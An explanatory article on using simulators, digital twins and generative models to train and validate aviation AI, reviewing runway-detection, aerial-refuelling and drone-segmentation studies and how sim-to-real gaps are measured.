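# Digital Twins and Simulation Data for Training and Validating AI in Aviation

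## Why aviation trains AI on simulated data, and what the gap is

Artificial intelligence in aviation includes programs that find a runway in a camera image, forecast delays, issue instructions to aircraft as an air traffic controller would, or move an aircraft's control surfaces. Many are machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow rules written by an engineer. Some of the examples are operational data, recorded from real aircraft, sensors, airports or air traffic, in service or in flight tests. Others are synthetic data, which come from a simulator, a game engine or a generative model.

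Developers use synthetic data both to train models and to test them. A model trained on poor synthetic images does badly on real ones, and developers will see this when they test it on real images. A poor synthetic test is harder to catch, because developers may have no later check that would expose its flaws before the system flies.

### Why recordings run short

Scheduled airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 85 accidents among them, four of them fatal. Seven involved runway excursions, where the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. One was a controlled flight into terrain, where a working aircraft hits the ground or water, often because the crew do not know they are in danger. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, defines an accident differently (it sets a minimum repair cost, for instance) and counted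 51, or one for every 759,646 flights. Loss of control in flight is a leading cause of deaths, but IATA found no such accidents in 2025, so that year's data had no examples of it for training a model.

Ordinary flights contain milder versions of trouble, such as unstable approaches, and the aircraft's recorders capture them, but the recordings are hard to obtain. Many US airlines analyse their own flight-recorder data in voluntary programmes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves. According to the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), an order that dates from 2003, participating airlines had until then not let even aggregate figures leave their premises. The order protects any data they choose to share from public disclosure, but the FAA acknowledges in it that operators are highly reluctant to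 share. ASIAS, a programme in which the FAA and the industry pool safety data, can query millions of flight records, but only under agreements with their owners, and the records are not public.

Murad and Ruocco (2025), in *Pre-Tactical Flight-Delay and Turnaround Forecasting with Synthetic Aviation Data*, describe airlines that fear disclosing schedule and delay data could affect their competitive strategies, which leaves smaller airlines and outside researchers without the historical data they need. Aly and Sharpanskykh (2026) note in *Synthetic Flight Data Generation Using Generative Models* that even a complete record contains far fewer diversions and cancellations than on-time flights, so a model has few examples of the cases it is supposed to predict.

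Some data would also be dangerous to record. *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images* (Rüter, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of aerial refuelling, where aircraft fly so close together that accidents have caused severe damage and occasionally deaths. European rules also often restrict low drone flights over cities and people. Test crews can deliberately rehearse some failures, but with safety margins that the real event lacks.

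Even a recorded image is of little use for ordinary training until a person has labelled it. Rüter cites 60 to 90 minutes per image for street scenes in which the annotator assigns every pixel to a class. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 10,000 to 15,000 hours. The figure comes from the car industry and from the slowest kind of labelling, so it is at the high end of the range. Drawing a box around a runway is much quicker.

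### Simulators, digital twins and generative models

A simulator is a program that computes how a system would look or behave, and it need not be linked to a particular real system. Rüter used a game engine, the software that draws the world of a video game, to make pictures of the basket at the end of a refuelling hose as the receiving aircraft's camera would see it. The program puts the basket at a random position in the camera's view and draws the scene. Because it set the position, it can also output the correct box around the basket. Labelling therefore takes almost no work, and dangerous positions are as easy to produce as safe ones. But the images vary only in the ways the builder programmed, so if the builder left out rain on the lens, none of the images will show it, however many the program makes.

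A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular real system that is updated with data from that system and can predict its behaviour. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of UK airspace that takes in radar tracks, controllers' instructions, flight data and weather. The twin can replay recorded traffic and, unlike the recordings alone, predict where the same aircraft would have gone under different instructions. There is no recording to check these predictions against, and the further the instructions stray from what controllers normally do, the more the predictions depend on the model.

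Some definitions of a digital twin are stricter than others. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) treats two-way interaction as central, so the model also acts on the real system. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) likewise requires that the twin can control its counterpart. An aerospace industry paper, AIA (2020), requires only updates from the real system throughout its life and some use in decisions. In January 2026, the UK twin ran on curated historical data and a one-way live feed was still in development, so it meets the looser requirements but not the stricter ones.

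A generative model starts from the recordings themselves. It fits the patterns in them and then draws new records that follow the same patterns. Murad and Ruocco trained four such models on about 1.4 million European flight records from 2019. The best one builds a flight record field by field, each field depending on those before it, much as a language model builds a sentence. Programs that learned to predict delays and turnaround times from its invented flights kept 95 to 97% of the performance of programs that learned from the real ones, when both faced real flights. (The real-data programs were not very good themselves: from schedules alone they explained at most 44% of the variation.)

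A generative model can produce synthetic records to replace those an airline will not release, though Liu and David warn that these can still leak information about the originals. It is less clear whether such a model can supply more of the rare cases, as Aly and Sharpanskykh hope. A generator trained on twelve diversions can recombine their features into a thousand synthetic ones, but it has no other real diversions to learn from.

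### Three subtractions under one name

"Sim-to-real gap" generally means the differences between what holds in simulation and what holds in operation. Authors also use the term for specific measures, but they don't all use the same one. Suppose a team trains two runway detectors of the same design, one on synthetic images and the other on real images, and gets the results below, which are invented for this example. AP is average precision, a score from 0 to 100 explained at the end of this section.

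| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Synthetic images | AP 90 |
| Synthetic images | Real images | AP 72 |
| Real images | The same real images | AP 78 |
| Synthetic images | Simulated approaches | Fails on 0.2% of approaches |
| Synthetic images | Approaches in service | Fails on 0.5% of approaches |

- The transfer gap is the synthetic-trained model's score on synthetic test data minus its score on real test data: 90 − 72 = 18 points.
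- The training-source difference is the real-trained model's score minus the synthetic-trained model's score, both on the same real test data: 78 − 72 = 6 points.
- The validation gap is the failure rate in operation minus the failure rate estimated in simulation: 0.5% − 0.2% = 0.3 percentage points. A positive value means that the simulation was too optimistic.

A reader who hears only that "the gap is 6" may conclude that the simulator is nearly as good as reality. That is true, but so is what the 18 suggests, that the real images are much harder for this model than the synthetic ones.

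Rüter gives the first two as formulas and uses the transfer gap. The transfer gap needs no real training data, which is usually scarce, and it compares a single model's scores, so differences in how the team trained two models cannot distort it. But a useless model can also have a tiny gap. A detector that scores 30 on synthetic images and 28 on real ones has a transfer gap of 2, so Rüter always considers the gap together with the score on real images.

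The training-source difference is more relevant to a developer choosing what data to buy, and it allows for real images being hard for any model. But it depends on how good the model trained on real data is, and it turns negative if that model is weak enough. In a study of driving scenes that Rüter mentions, synthetic training came close to real training, but the real training set held only 200 to 300 images. The choice of real data matters too. In another study Rüter cites, a car detector trained on synthetic images did better on one real street dataset than the same detector trained on a different real street dataset.

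A model has a validation gap whenever its failure rate is estimated in a simulator, even if it was trained entirely on real recordings. The gap cannbe calculated from AP scores, because they measure how well a detector places boxes, not whether an approach fails. In flight, the detector's output steers the aircraft, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image, so small errors may cancel out or build up. A test that includes this effect is called closed-loop. The gap is hard to measure because the failure rate in operation is usually unknown, since counting rare failures takes an enormous number of flights.

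### Where the differences come from

- Synthetic images differ from real ones in colour, texture, shadows and the sharpness of edges, sometimes in ways that people do not notice.
- Real sensors add noise, blur, distortion and delay, and a simulator that leaves them out produces data that is too clean.
- Simulators simplify physics such as air resistance and friction, so a simulated aircraft does not respond quite as the real one would.
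- Real pilots and controllers mishear, hesitate, improvise and take shortcuts, while simulated ones tend to do what their program prescribes.
- The mix of situations can be wrong even if each situation is realistic, for example when a tenth of the synthetic approaches take place at night and a third of the real ones do.
- Some events never appear in the simulation because nobody thought of them.

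The first two are the easiest to study, since anyone with a set of real images can look for them. Rüter reports that a single measure of image noise was enough to distinguish one well-known street dataset from its synthetic copy. No comparison can reveal the last one until the event happens.

### Conditions, scores and remedies

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a runway detector, it might specify distance, approach angle, weather and time of day. Developers can then check a dataset against the ODD. Representativeness is how well a dataset's distribution matches the distribution met in operation. It is a stricter requirement than coverage, because a dataset can contain every condition in the ODD but in the wrong proportions.

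Scoring an object detector starts with measuring how much the box it predicts overlaps the box in the label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a correct detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but a false one at 0.75.

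Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. If there are ten runways and the model reports eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. The model gives each detection a confidence score. When a developer lowers the cut-off for accepting detections, recall rises or stays level and precision usually falls. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this cut-off changes, so a high AP means that the model finds most objects with few false detections. The common strict version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 to account for how accurately the boxes are placed, so an AP of 60 on this version is a much stronger result than an AP of 60 at a threshold of 0.5 alone.

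The gap has two standard remedies. Domain randomisation varies the simulation's textures, lighting and backgrounds, or its masses and friction, so widely that reality resembles one more variation. Domain adaptation trains a model to represent synthetic and real inputs in similar ways. It needs some real data, though not necessarily labelled data, so it cannot be used for situations that nobody has recorded.

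Researchers disagree about whether randomisation is better than realism. In Rüter's literature review, some see strong evidence that synthetic images must be highly realistic, others found that graphics settings made little difference, and several rank variety above both realism and quantity. In one comparison on real street images, a car detector trained on randomised scenes beat one trained on a careful synthetic copy of those streets, but both did much worse than a detector trained on the real images. In aviation, Rüter expects that deliberately giving up realism would complicate certification, because current certification efforts centre on the ODD and on training and evaluation data that share a distribution. Varying the settings within realistic ranges therefore looks safer.

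Checking whether two datasets match requires a measure of the distance between their distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares the share of each dataset that lies at or below every possible value and takes the largest difference. For a single quantity, the Wasserstein distance is the average amount the values in one dataset would have to move to match the other.

Suppose four real flights have delays of 0, 5, 10 and 30 minutes. One generator produces 0, 5, 10 and 32, and another produces 0, 5, 10 and 90. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the real flights is 0.25 for both generators, because one value in four is out of place. The Wasserstein distance is 2/4 = 0.5 minutes for the first generator and 60/4 = 15 minutes for the second. The Wasserstein distance is more useful when it matters how far off the wrong values are, as it does for delays.

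Good scores on such measures do not guarantee useful data. Murad and Ruocco report one minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, so 1 is a perfect match. Their simplest generator scored 0.88 on this measure and above 0.98 on preserving correlations between columns. Yet a basic classifier could easily tell its flights from real ones, and prediction models trained on them performed only about half as well as those trained on real data. A generator can match each column, and roughly match each pair of columns, but still combine airlines, airports and times in ways that no real schedule does.

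A worse weakness of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is that it barely changes when simulated data omits rare events. If accidents happen once in 759,646 flights and a generator never produces any, the omission can add at most about 0.0000013 to the distance.

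## Finding runways in camera images

Many airliners can already land themselves using radio signals from the airport. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic landings require expensive equipment and reduce the number of aircraft an airport can accept each hour, so crews use them only in bad weather. A system that finds the runway with a camera would need no equipment on the ground. To train one, developers need pictures of many runways from many angles, and taking real pictures means flying to each runway. According to *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight*, Acubed, a unit of Airbus, flies an aircraft with cameras to airports throughout the United States and supplements the pictures with images from a flight simulator and a game engine.

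### From picture to position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides vision-based landing into three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway. A second program locates the runway's four corners and edge lines in the part of the image inside the box. A final program, which needs no machine learning, computes the camera's position from where those corners appear in the image.

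The accuracy this requires depends on distance. The images in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees. From 6,000 metres away, a runway 45 metres wide is 6.7 pixels wide in the image. If the system judged distance from that width alone and measured it one pixel too large, it would place the aircraft almost 800 metres too close. From 280 metres, the runway is about 143 pixels wide, and the same error shifts the estimate by only 2 metres. A real system can also use the runway's length and angles and combine many images, but at long range it still has very few pixels to work with.

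Bougacha and colleagues took the three-stage design from Daedalean, a Swiss company that tested its own landing system in Florida in March 2021. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) report two flights and eighteen approaches, with FAA researchers present. They write that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Although eighteen approaches can reveal common faults, they are too few to measure how often rare ones occur.

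### How a simulator labels its own images

A program that draws a runway already has what it needs to label it. Ducoffe and colleagues store the latitude, longitude and altitude of each runway's four corners. For every image, their program converts each corner into a position relative to the camera: X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead. The corner then appears at pixel

u = c₁ + f·X/Z, v = c₂ + f·Y/Z

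where (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. To get f, the program divides half the image width by the tangent of half the field of view, which gives 887 for the LARD 2.0 images. The smallest upright rectangle around the four points is the detector's label. Once somebody has entered a runway's corners, the program can label any number of images of it.

The labels can be no more accurate than the stored corner coordinates. The open database that Bougacha and colleagues started from was usually off by a few metres. The same coordinates also fall on slightly different spots in different programs, because the programs align their satellite photographs differently, use different ground heights or simplify the terrain. If every label is shifted 5 metres sideways on a runway 45 metres wide, the label and the true box share 40 metres out of a combined 50, which gives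 an IoU of 0.8. A detector that located every runway perfectly would then fail the three strictest of the ten thresholds in AP and score at most 70.

So Bougacha and colleagues measured the corners again in each program. They placed a virtual camera directly above each runway threshold, the start of the part used for landing, and discarded pictures with missing markings. They trained a small detector on 500 hand-labelled pictures to find the painted stripes at the threshold. They then used the camera's known position and height to convert the outer corners of the stripes from pixels to latitude and longitude, producing a separate table of corners for each image source.

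### Which views to simulate

The operational design domain (ODD) in LARD 2.0 is mostly geometric. The aircraft is between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold, at most 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. These limits form a cone about 630 metres wide at the far end and 30 metres at the near end. The maximum bank angle falls from 30 degrees either way at the far end to 10 degrees at the near end. Conditions are always clear daylight.

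Bougacha and colleagues drew positions uniformly within these ranges, ten in each of three distance bands for every runway. Uniform draws cover the cone but are not representative, since real aircraft stay mostly near its middle.

In 2021, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues, in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, took positions from recorded flights instead. Most commercial aircraft broadcast their position over a system called ADS-B, and researchers can query an archive of these broadcasts. For one runway at Lisbon, the team kept points within 9 nautical miles, below 3,000 metres, from aircraft that were inbound and descending by at least 2.5 metres per second. They generated new positions from these in three ways:

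- They fitted normal distributions to the aircraft's height and sideways offset, with a mean and spread that changed smoothly with distance.
- They fitted the same distributions separately for each nautical mile.
- They picked recorded points and moved each one at random within a 40-metre box.

Only the shifted recordings included aircraft that had turned onto the centreline late. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so it put some aircraft on the side that no real traffic came from.

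The team rendered 8,000 images with each method in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator, and trained a detector on each set. The detectors scored about the same on later Lisbon traffic. The choice of airport mattered far more. Scores dropped sharply on simulated images of Paris-Orly and fell to a fraction of the Lisbon level at Hamad airport in Qatar. Changes in cloud, time of day or the aircraft's attitude lowered scores much less. Recorded tracks can make the mix of positions realistic, but they do not make up for too few airports in the training data. A developer can combine realistic positions with a wider range of airports, because the LARD 2.0 generator also accepts lists of positions from recorded tracks.

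Lindén and colleagues also had videos of ten real landings at Stockholm Skavsta. A detector trained only on frames from these videos reached an average AP of 78.5. One that trained on synthetic images before training on these frames reached 79.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because every landing was at Skavsta, the detector always had real training images of the airport it was tested on. The team expected synthetic data to help more at an airport new to the detector.

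### New airports, by day and by night

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO trained runway detectors on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports and 10,000 synthetic images from X-Plane 12. The synthetic images showed 199 airports around the world, including those 19. They tested every detector on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

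In a second round, the team replaced half of the synthetic images with night scenes. Neither round used real night images for training.

| Training data | Day AP, no night images in training | Day AP, with synthetic night images | Night AP, with synthetic night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only (never includes night) | 58.60 | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic only | 59.04 | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.25 | 66.77 | 43.38 |
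| Both, in equal numbers at each step | 64.01 | 64.73 | 42.00 |
| Both, with domain adaptation | 63.66 | 67.50 | 43.75 |

By day, the training-source difference between real-only and synthetic-only training is −0.44 points, so X-Plane images were as useful as the real ones. But there were ten times as many X-Plane images, from ten times as many airports, so the study cannot separate the effect of an image's origin from the effects of quantity and variety. The team could have isolated the effect of origin by training a detector on 1,000 synthetic images from the same 19 airports.

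The real images also had weaknesses. Chigot and colleagues describe them as repetitive. They computed the labels from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, which gives wrong boxes when the equipment is out of calibration or a cloud hides the runway. Every detector, including the synthetic-only one, started from a network already trained on real photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday pictures. The team suggests this as one reason the synthetic-only detector did so well.

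In the table, adding 1,000 real images to the 10,000 synthetic ones raised daytime AP from 59.04 to 65.25. They increased the total by only a tenth, and the synthetic set already included all 19 airports, so quantity and variety explain little of this gain. The real images seem to have supplied something that X-Plane's did not, even though they averaged less than one per training batch of eight.

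At night, the detectors trained with synthetic night scenes scored about 28 points higher than the detector trained only on real images. It is unclear how much of that gain, if any, came from the extra airports instead of the darkness, because Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained on synthetic daytime images. Adding the real images, all taken by day, raised the daytime score by 9 points in this round but the night score by only 0.16.

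With only 200 test images, some of these differences could be due to chance. If AP behaved like a simple percentage, 200 independent images would leave an uncertainty of about 7 points either way around a score of 60. The images are not independent, because they show only eight airports and pictures of the same airport look alike, which adds to the uncertainty. But all the detectors were tested on the same images, so the differences between them are more certain than the scores themselves. A 28-point difference at night is very unlikely to be chance, but the half-point by which domain adaptation beat synthetic-only training at night could easily be. The daytime gain of 6 points from mixing is probably real, though the team reports no repeated training runs that would show how much scores vary by chance.

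Two hundred images are weak evidence that a detector is safe. Even if it found the runway in all of them and the images were independent, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

### Drawing real and synthetic runways together

*Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the domain adaptation method in the last row of the table, originally for street scenes. The method separately addresses an appearance gap, such as different textures and lighting, and a content gap, such as different sizes, positions and frequencies of objects.

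To address the appearance gap, they add a term to the detector's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The detector represents each object in an image as a list of numbers, called its features. A set of k synthetic runways has features s₁ to sₖ, and a set of k real ones has features r₁ to rₖ.

1. For each synthetic runway sᵢ, the program computes a weighted average mᵢ of the real runways. The weight of rⱼ is proportional to exp(−|sᵢ − rⱼ|²), so the most similar real runways dominate.
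2. It then goes back from mᵢ to the synthetic runways and gives each sₙ a probability proportional to exp(−|sₙ − mᵢ|²).
3. The loss is the average of −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of returning to the runway it started from.

Suppose each runway has a single feature, and two synthetic runways have values 0 and 4. If the real ones have values 1 and 5, the trip from 0 leads to about 1 and returns to 0 with a probability of 99.97%, so the loss is almost zero. If the real ones have values 10 and 11, the trip from 0 leads to about 10, which is closer to 4 than to 0, and the loss for that trip is about 64. Training then changes the features so that each synthetic runway has a real counterpart nearby. But the loss depends only on which runway is nearer. If all the real runways differed from the synthetic ones by the same amount in a separate feature, the loss would stay near zero and the difference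 could remain.

Chigot and colleagues multiplied this term by 0.1 and added it to the usual detection loss. They left out the part of the method that addresses the content gap by balancing the types of object and giving more weight to synthetic objects whose size and position are common in real images. They considered this part unnecessary because they had only one type of object and its size was fairly consistent.

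That may be why the benefit was small. On one street dataset with eight types of object, Prabhu and colleagues raised AP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) from 39.0 to 48.5 with the full method, but only to 41.8 with the alignment loss alone. With cars as the only object, alignment alone added 2.4 points. For runways, the fairest comparison is with the detector that also used equal numbers of real and synthetic images. Compared with that detector, the one with alignment scored 0.35 points lower by day in the first round, but 2.77 points higher by day and 1.75 higher at night in the second. Compared with simple random mixing, the second-round gains were only 0.73 and 0.37 points.

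### One image source against another

That study took its synthetic images only from X-Plane, while Bougacha and colleagues used five sources. Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS place satellite photographs over a terrain model, and Google Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings. X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator render scenery as video games do. The team started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept 260 with good enough imagery, which together had about 980 runways. After the team removed images with faults such as smeared markings or a camera below ground, about 110,000 remained, with between 18,000 (Bing Maps) and 26,000 (Flight Simulator) from each source. The team used half of the airports for training and half for testing.

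They trained eleven detectors of the same design: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio did best and the one trained on X-Plane clearly did worst. The X-Plane detector worked well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source, which the team attributes to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images.

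The comparison somewhat favours the five-source detector, which had several times as many training images as any single-source detector and had trained on every source in the test. The detectors trained on four sources are a better guide to how variety helps on an unfamiliar source. They came close to the five-source detector, including on the source left out of their training, and the one trained without Google Earth Studio beat it on Flight Simulator images.

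A separate experiment examined runways at the edge of the ODD. Many airports have several runways, so an image may show one just outside the cone. If a detector finds it, the usual scoring counts a false detection. One detector, trained only on runways inside the cone, scored an AP of 69.7 on them. A second, also trained on runways just outside the cone, scored 62.7 on the same test. The second detector found 7,808 of the 8,178 runways in that outer band, while the first found 4,632. When the outer runways were counted as correct, the second detector scored 69.4 and the first scored 65.0. A detector can therefore score lower because it finds real runways that its developers chose not to label.

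### From satellite pictures to real landings

All of the LARD 2.0 test images are synthetic, so the results show how detectors transfer between simulators, not to real cameras. In this family of datasets, the best evidence on transfer to real cameras comes from the first LARD. Its 14,433 training images are all from Google Earth Studio, but it also includes frames from videos of real landings, in which people marked the runway corners by hand. It had 103 of these frames at first and later more than 1,800.

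*YOLO-RWY* (2024) reports a detector trained from scratch on the synthetic images alone. Its AP was 76.0 on synthetic images of new airports, 61.1 on real images in normal conditions and 41.3 on real images in difficult conditions such as fog, snow or low light. The transfer gap was about 15 points in normal conditions and 35 in difficult ones.

Much of the gap in normal conditions came from shrinking the images, not from the simulator. The detector first reduced each image to 640 pixels, which left distant runways tiny, and some of the real frames were 3,840 pixels wide. Testing the same detector at 1,280 pixels raised its score to 78.5 on synthetic images and 74.4 on normal real ones, reducing the gap to 4 points. The gap between synthetic images and real ones in difficult conditions was still 27 points. At the smaller image size, further training that included the normal real images raised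 the score on the difficult ones from 41.3 to 58.2, so real images helped even without showing the difficult conditions.

The score on synthetic images was also a poor guide for choosing between designs, because several changes to the network raised it but lowered the scores on real images.

### The disagreement over X-Plane

Chigot and colleagues' detector, trained on X-Plane images, did as well on real images as one trained on real images. Bougacha and colleagues also trained a detector on X-Plane images, but it was the worst of the eleven in their LARD 2.0 tests. Both results can be true because the test images were so different. The LARD 2.0 tests have no pictures from a real camera, and a detector that fails on satellite photographs stretched over terrain may still work on real camera pictures.

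The detectors also differed in design. Chigot and colleagues' detector met a modest standard, since the real-only detector was trained on data from only 19 airports. An AP of 59 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

The LARD 2.0 result is a good reason not to rely on a single source of images, but only weak evidence that X-Plane in particular is unsuitable for training detectors for real cameras. Testing the eleven detectors on the real landing images from the first LARD would help settle this, but Bougacha and colleagues report no such test.

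### Measuring how close simulated images are to real ones

When real test images are scarce, developers can measure how closely synthetic images resemble real ones instead of testing a detector on real images. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of runway approaches, does this. It is meant to provide data for developing navigation systems that give a timely warning when their position estimate is unreliable, for use in landings up to Category III, the category with the lowest visibility. This requires whole approaches rather than single images, so PASS computes a flight path and uses it both to simulate motion-sensor readings and to move two virtual cameras through an airport scene in a game engine.

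Users can change the light or weather, or add birds, without changing the flight path. They can also shift the stored runway map relative to the runway in the image to imitate a navigation database error.

Zhu and colleagues ran two existing navigation programs on approaches to three airports, giving each program the exact starting position. Over the last 30 seconds, one program drifted by 20 to 41 metres and the other by 3 to 19 metres, depending on the airport. Developers can learn about real landings from these figures only if real images would cause similar errors.

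Two common measures of image similarity first pass every image through a network trained on photographs, which turns it into a list of features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) then treats each set of features as a normal distribution and compares the means and the spreads. With a single feature it is

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each set. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It uses a similarity function k, which is high for two images with similar features:

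MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 × average k(real, synthetic)

If the two sets have the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero apart from sampling error.

A small distance does not show that the synthetic images cover the ODD. Suppose 99% of real approaches take place by day and 1% at night, and an image feature averages 0 by day and 5 at night, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A simulator that reproduces the daytime images perfectly but produces no night images gets an FID of 0.016. A simulator that includes the right share of night images but tints every image slightly, shifting the feature by 0.5, gets 0.25, about fifteen times as much. MMD has the same weakness. If a simulator leaves out a condition that makes up 1% of real images and gets everything else right, the MMD is 1% of the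 distance between that condition and the rest.

The real images may not cover the ODD either. In Chigot and colleagues' study, the real training images were all taken in daytime. Replacing half of the synthetic images with night scenes would almost certainly have increased the FID between the synthetic and real sets. A developer who chose data by FID would therefore have rejected the night scenes, even though they were probably the main reason the detectors worked at night.

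Zhu and colleagues also point out that FID is biased in small samples and that a low FID does not guarantee that each type of scene is right. For the different measure they propose, they sorted 469 real and 404 simulated images into coastal, desert, mountain and urban airports, and reduced each image to a point on a two-dimensional map. A simulated image passes if it is closer to real images of its own type than to those of at least two of the other three types. In five selected runs of the mapping program, 90 to 95% of the images passed.

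This test is easy to pass, because an image that resembled no particular type would still rank first or second out of four about half the time by luck. In four of the five runs, only 20 of the 41 coastal images from the middle part of the approach passed, which is no better than chance. When the team merged coastal with urban airports and left out some images, including 61 that mixed desert and coast, the average rose to 98%. Real and simulated images can also differ visibly despite a high score, and on the map they often formed neighbouring but separate clusters.

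A more direct check would run the same navigation program on real and simulated approaches to the same runway and compare the errors. Zhu and colleagues could not do this because confidentiality limited their access to recordings from controlled flights, and many of the real images, which came from LARD and public videos, lacked a record of the aircraft's position or the camera's geometry.

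## Aerial refuelling and low-altitude scenes from a game engine

The runway studies took most of their images from existing simulators and map services. Rüter's thesis, introduced earlier, used scenes built for two particular aviation tasks, plus a public set of synthetic street scenes. He trained over 1,700 variants of image-recognition networks on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The first aviation task, finding a refuelling basket that is usually seen against the sky, is visually simple. The second is to label every pixel in drone images of a village. Networks trained on synthetic images did better than those trained on real images on the first task and clearly worse on the second, though both comparisons have weaknesses.

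### The refuelling scene

In this kind of refuelling, a tanker tows a hose that ends in a basket called the drogue. The receiving pilot steers a rigid tube, the probe, into the drogue. The German armed forces' aircraft test centre gave Rüter four videos of a Tornado jet refuelling from an Airbus A400M, filmed from the Tornado's probe. Five randomly chosen approaches yielded 5,487 hand-labelled images. He used the 518 images of the shortest approach for training and validation (checking a network while it trains) and the remaining 4,969 for testing.

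The synthetic images come from Unreal Engine, a game engine. Rüter took most of the ranges from NATO's refuelling procedures and the aircraft's limits, rather than copying the positions in the videos, so that the images would cover refuelling in general. The altitude varies from 5,000 to 25,000 feet. The drogue is up to 24 feet ahead of the probe tip, and in some images it is partly cut off by the edge or out of sight. Three dates, three times of day and three levels of cloud give 27 settings. One workstation produced 15,579 labelled images in under 12 hours.

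Some details are wrong. Rüter had no 3D model of a Tornado, so the receiving aircraft is a modified F-16, whose probe looks different. The hose is simply a straight line. He assumed that neither the probe nor the hose would matter much, because their positions relative to the drogue change from image to image.

### One short recording against 8,000 drawings

He trained three detectors of the same design and tested them on the four unseen approaches. AP here is the strict version.

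| Training images | AP on real test images |
|---|---|
| 414 real | 64.3 |
| 8,000 synthetic | 78.1 |
| 8,000 synthetic, with motion blur added | 82.6 |

The training-source difference is therefore −13.8 points without blur and −18.3 with it. All three detectors found the drogue when it was fully visible in fair conditions. The detector trained on real data often missed drogues that were partly outside the image. Rüter attributes this to a single approach containing few such views, while the generator deliberately produced many. This is plausible, but he bases it on inspecting predictions and gives no separate score for partly visible drogues.

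The result also depends on the lack of variety in the 414 real images. They all come from one approach, which lasted about 20 seconds if Rüter kept every frame of the video, so many are nearly identical. The synthetic set was almost twenty times as large. Rüter had labels for all five approaches, so he could have trained on four and tested on the fifth, holding out each in turn, to see how well a model trained on more varied real images performs. He reasonably used only one approach because real data is usually scarce in aviation, but the result therefore shows only that training on synthetic images worked better than training on one short recording, not that it works better than training on real data in general.

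The detector trained on real images was also at a disadvantage because it used training settings that Rüter had chosen for synthetic images, and he did not try motion blur on it. Comparing 64.3 with 78.1 is fairer than comparing 64.3 with 82.6.

The detector trained on synthetic images also sometimes mistook the probe for the drogue, which the real-trained detector rarely did. The real training images all showed the Tornado's probe from the same camera position, so the real-trained detector had learned to ignore it. The synthetic images showed a different probe, and the assumption that this would not matter was wrong. These false detections often had low confidence, and a confidence cut-off would remove those. Rüter also suggests ignoring the area around the probe, but the drogue has to enter that area just before contact. The real-trained detector made false detections too, and some were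 harder to filter out. In one image, it put two boxes of different sizes around the same drogue, both with equally high confidence.

All the test images show the same type of tanker and receiver and were taken with the same camera. They are good evidence that the detector transfers from the game engine to this camera, but they don't show how well it would work with other types of tanker or drogue.

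### A village seen from a drone

For the second task, the real images come from Ruralscapes, a public set of 20 drone videos of a mountainous rural area in Europe. Volunteers labelled 1,127 frames, averaging 45 minutes per frame, or about 845 hours in total. Rüter used 652 of these images for training, 164 for validation and 311, from separate videos, for testing.

The synthetic version came from a master's thesis that he supervised. It was built from a ready-made mountain landscape in Unreal Engine, with the valley floor flattened and the peaks smoothed. A road with cars and people, houses with varied roofs and walls, and greenery in adjusted colours were added. The virtual valley resembles the real one but does not reproduce its layout. It supplied 1,569 training images.

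The score is again based on IoU, this time counted in pixels. For roads, IoU is the number of pixels marked as road in both the network's output and the human labels, divided by the number marked as road in either. The overall score is the mean IoU over six classes.

| Class | Trained on real images | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on synthetic images with contrast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
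| Road | 56.1 | 25.0 | 30.1 |
| Person | 58.4 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Building | 78.4 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Car | 35.2 | 22.0 | 25.4 |
| Background | 86.8 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Greenery | 86.9 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| Mean of the six | 67.0 | 49.5 | 51.6 |

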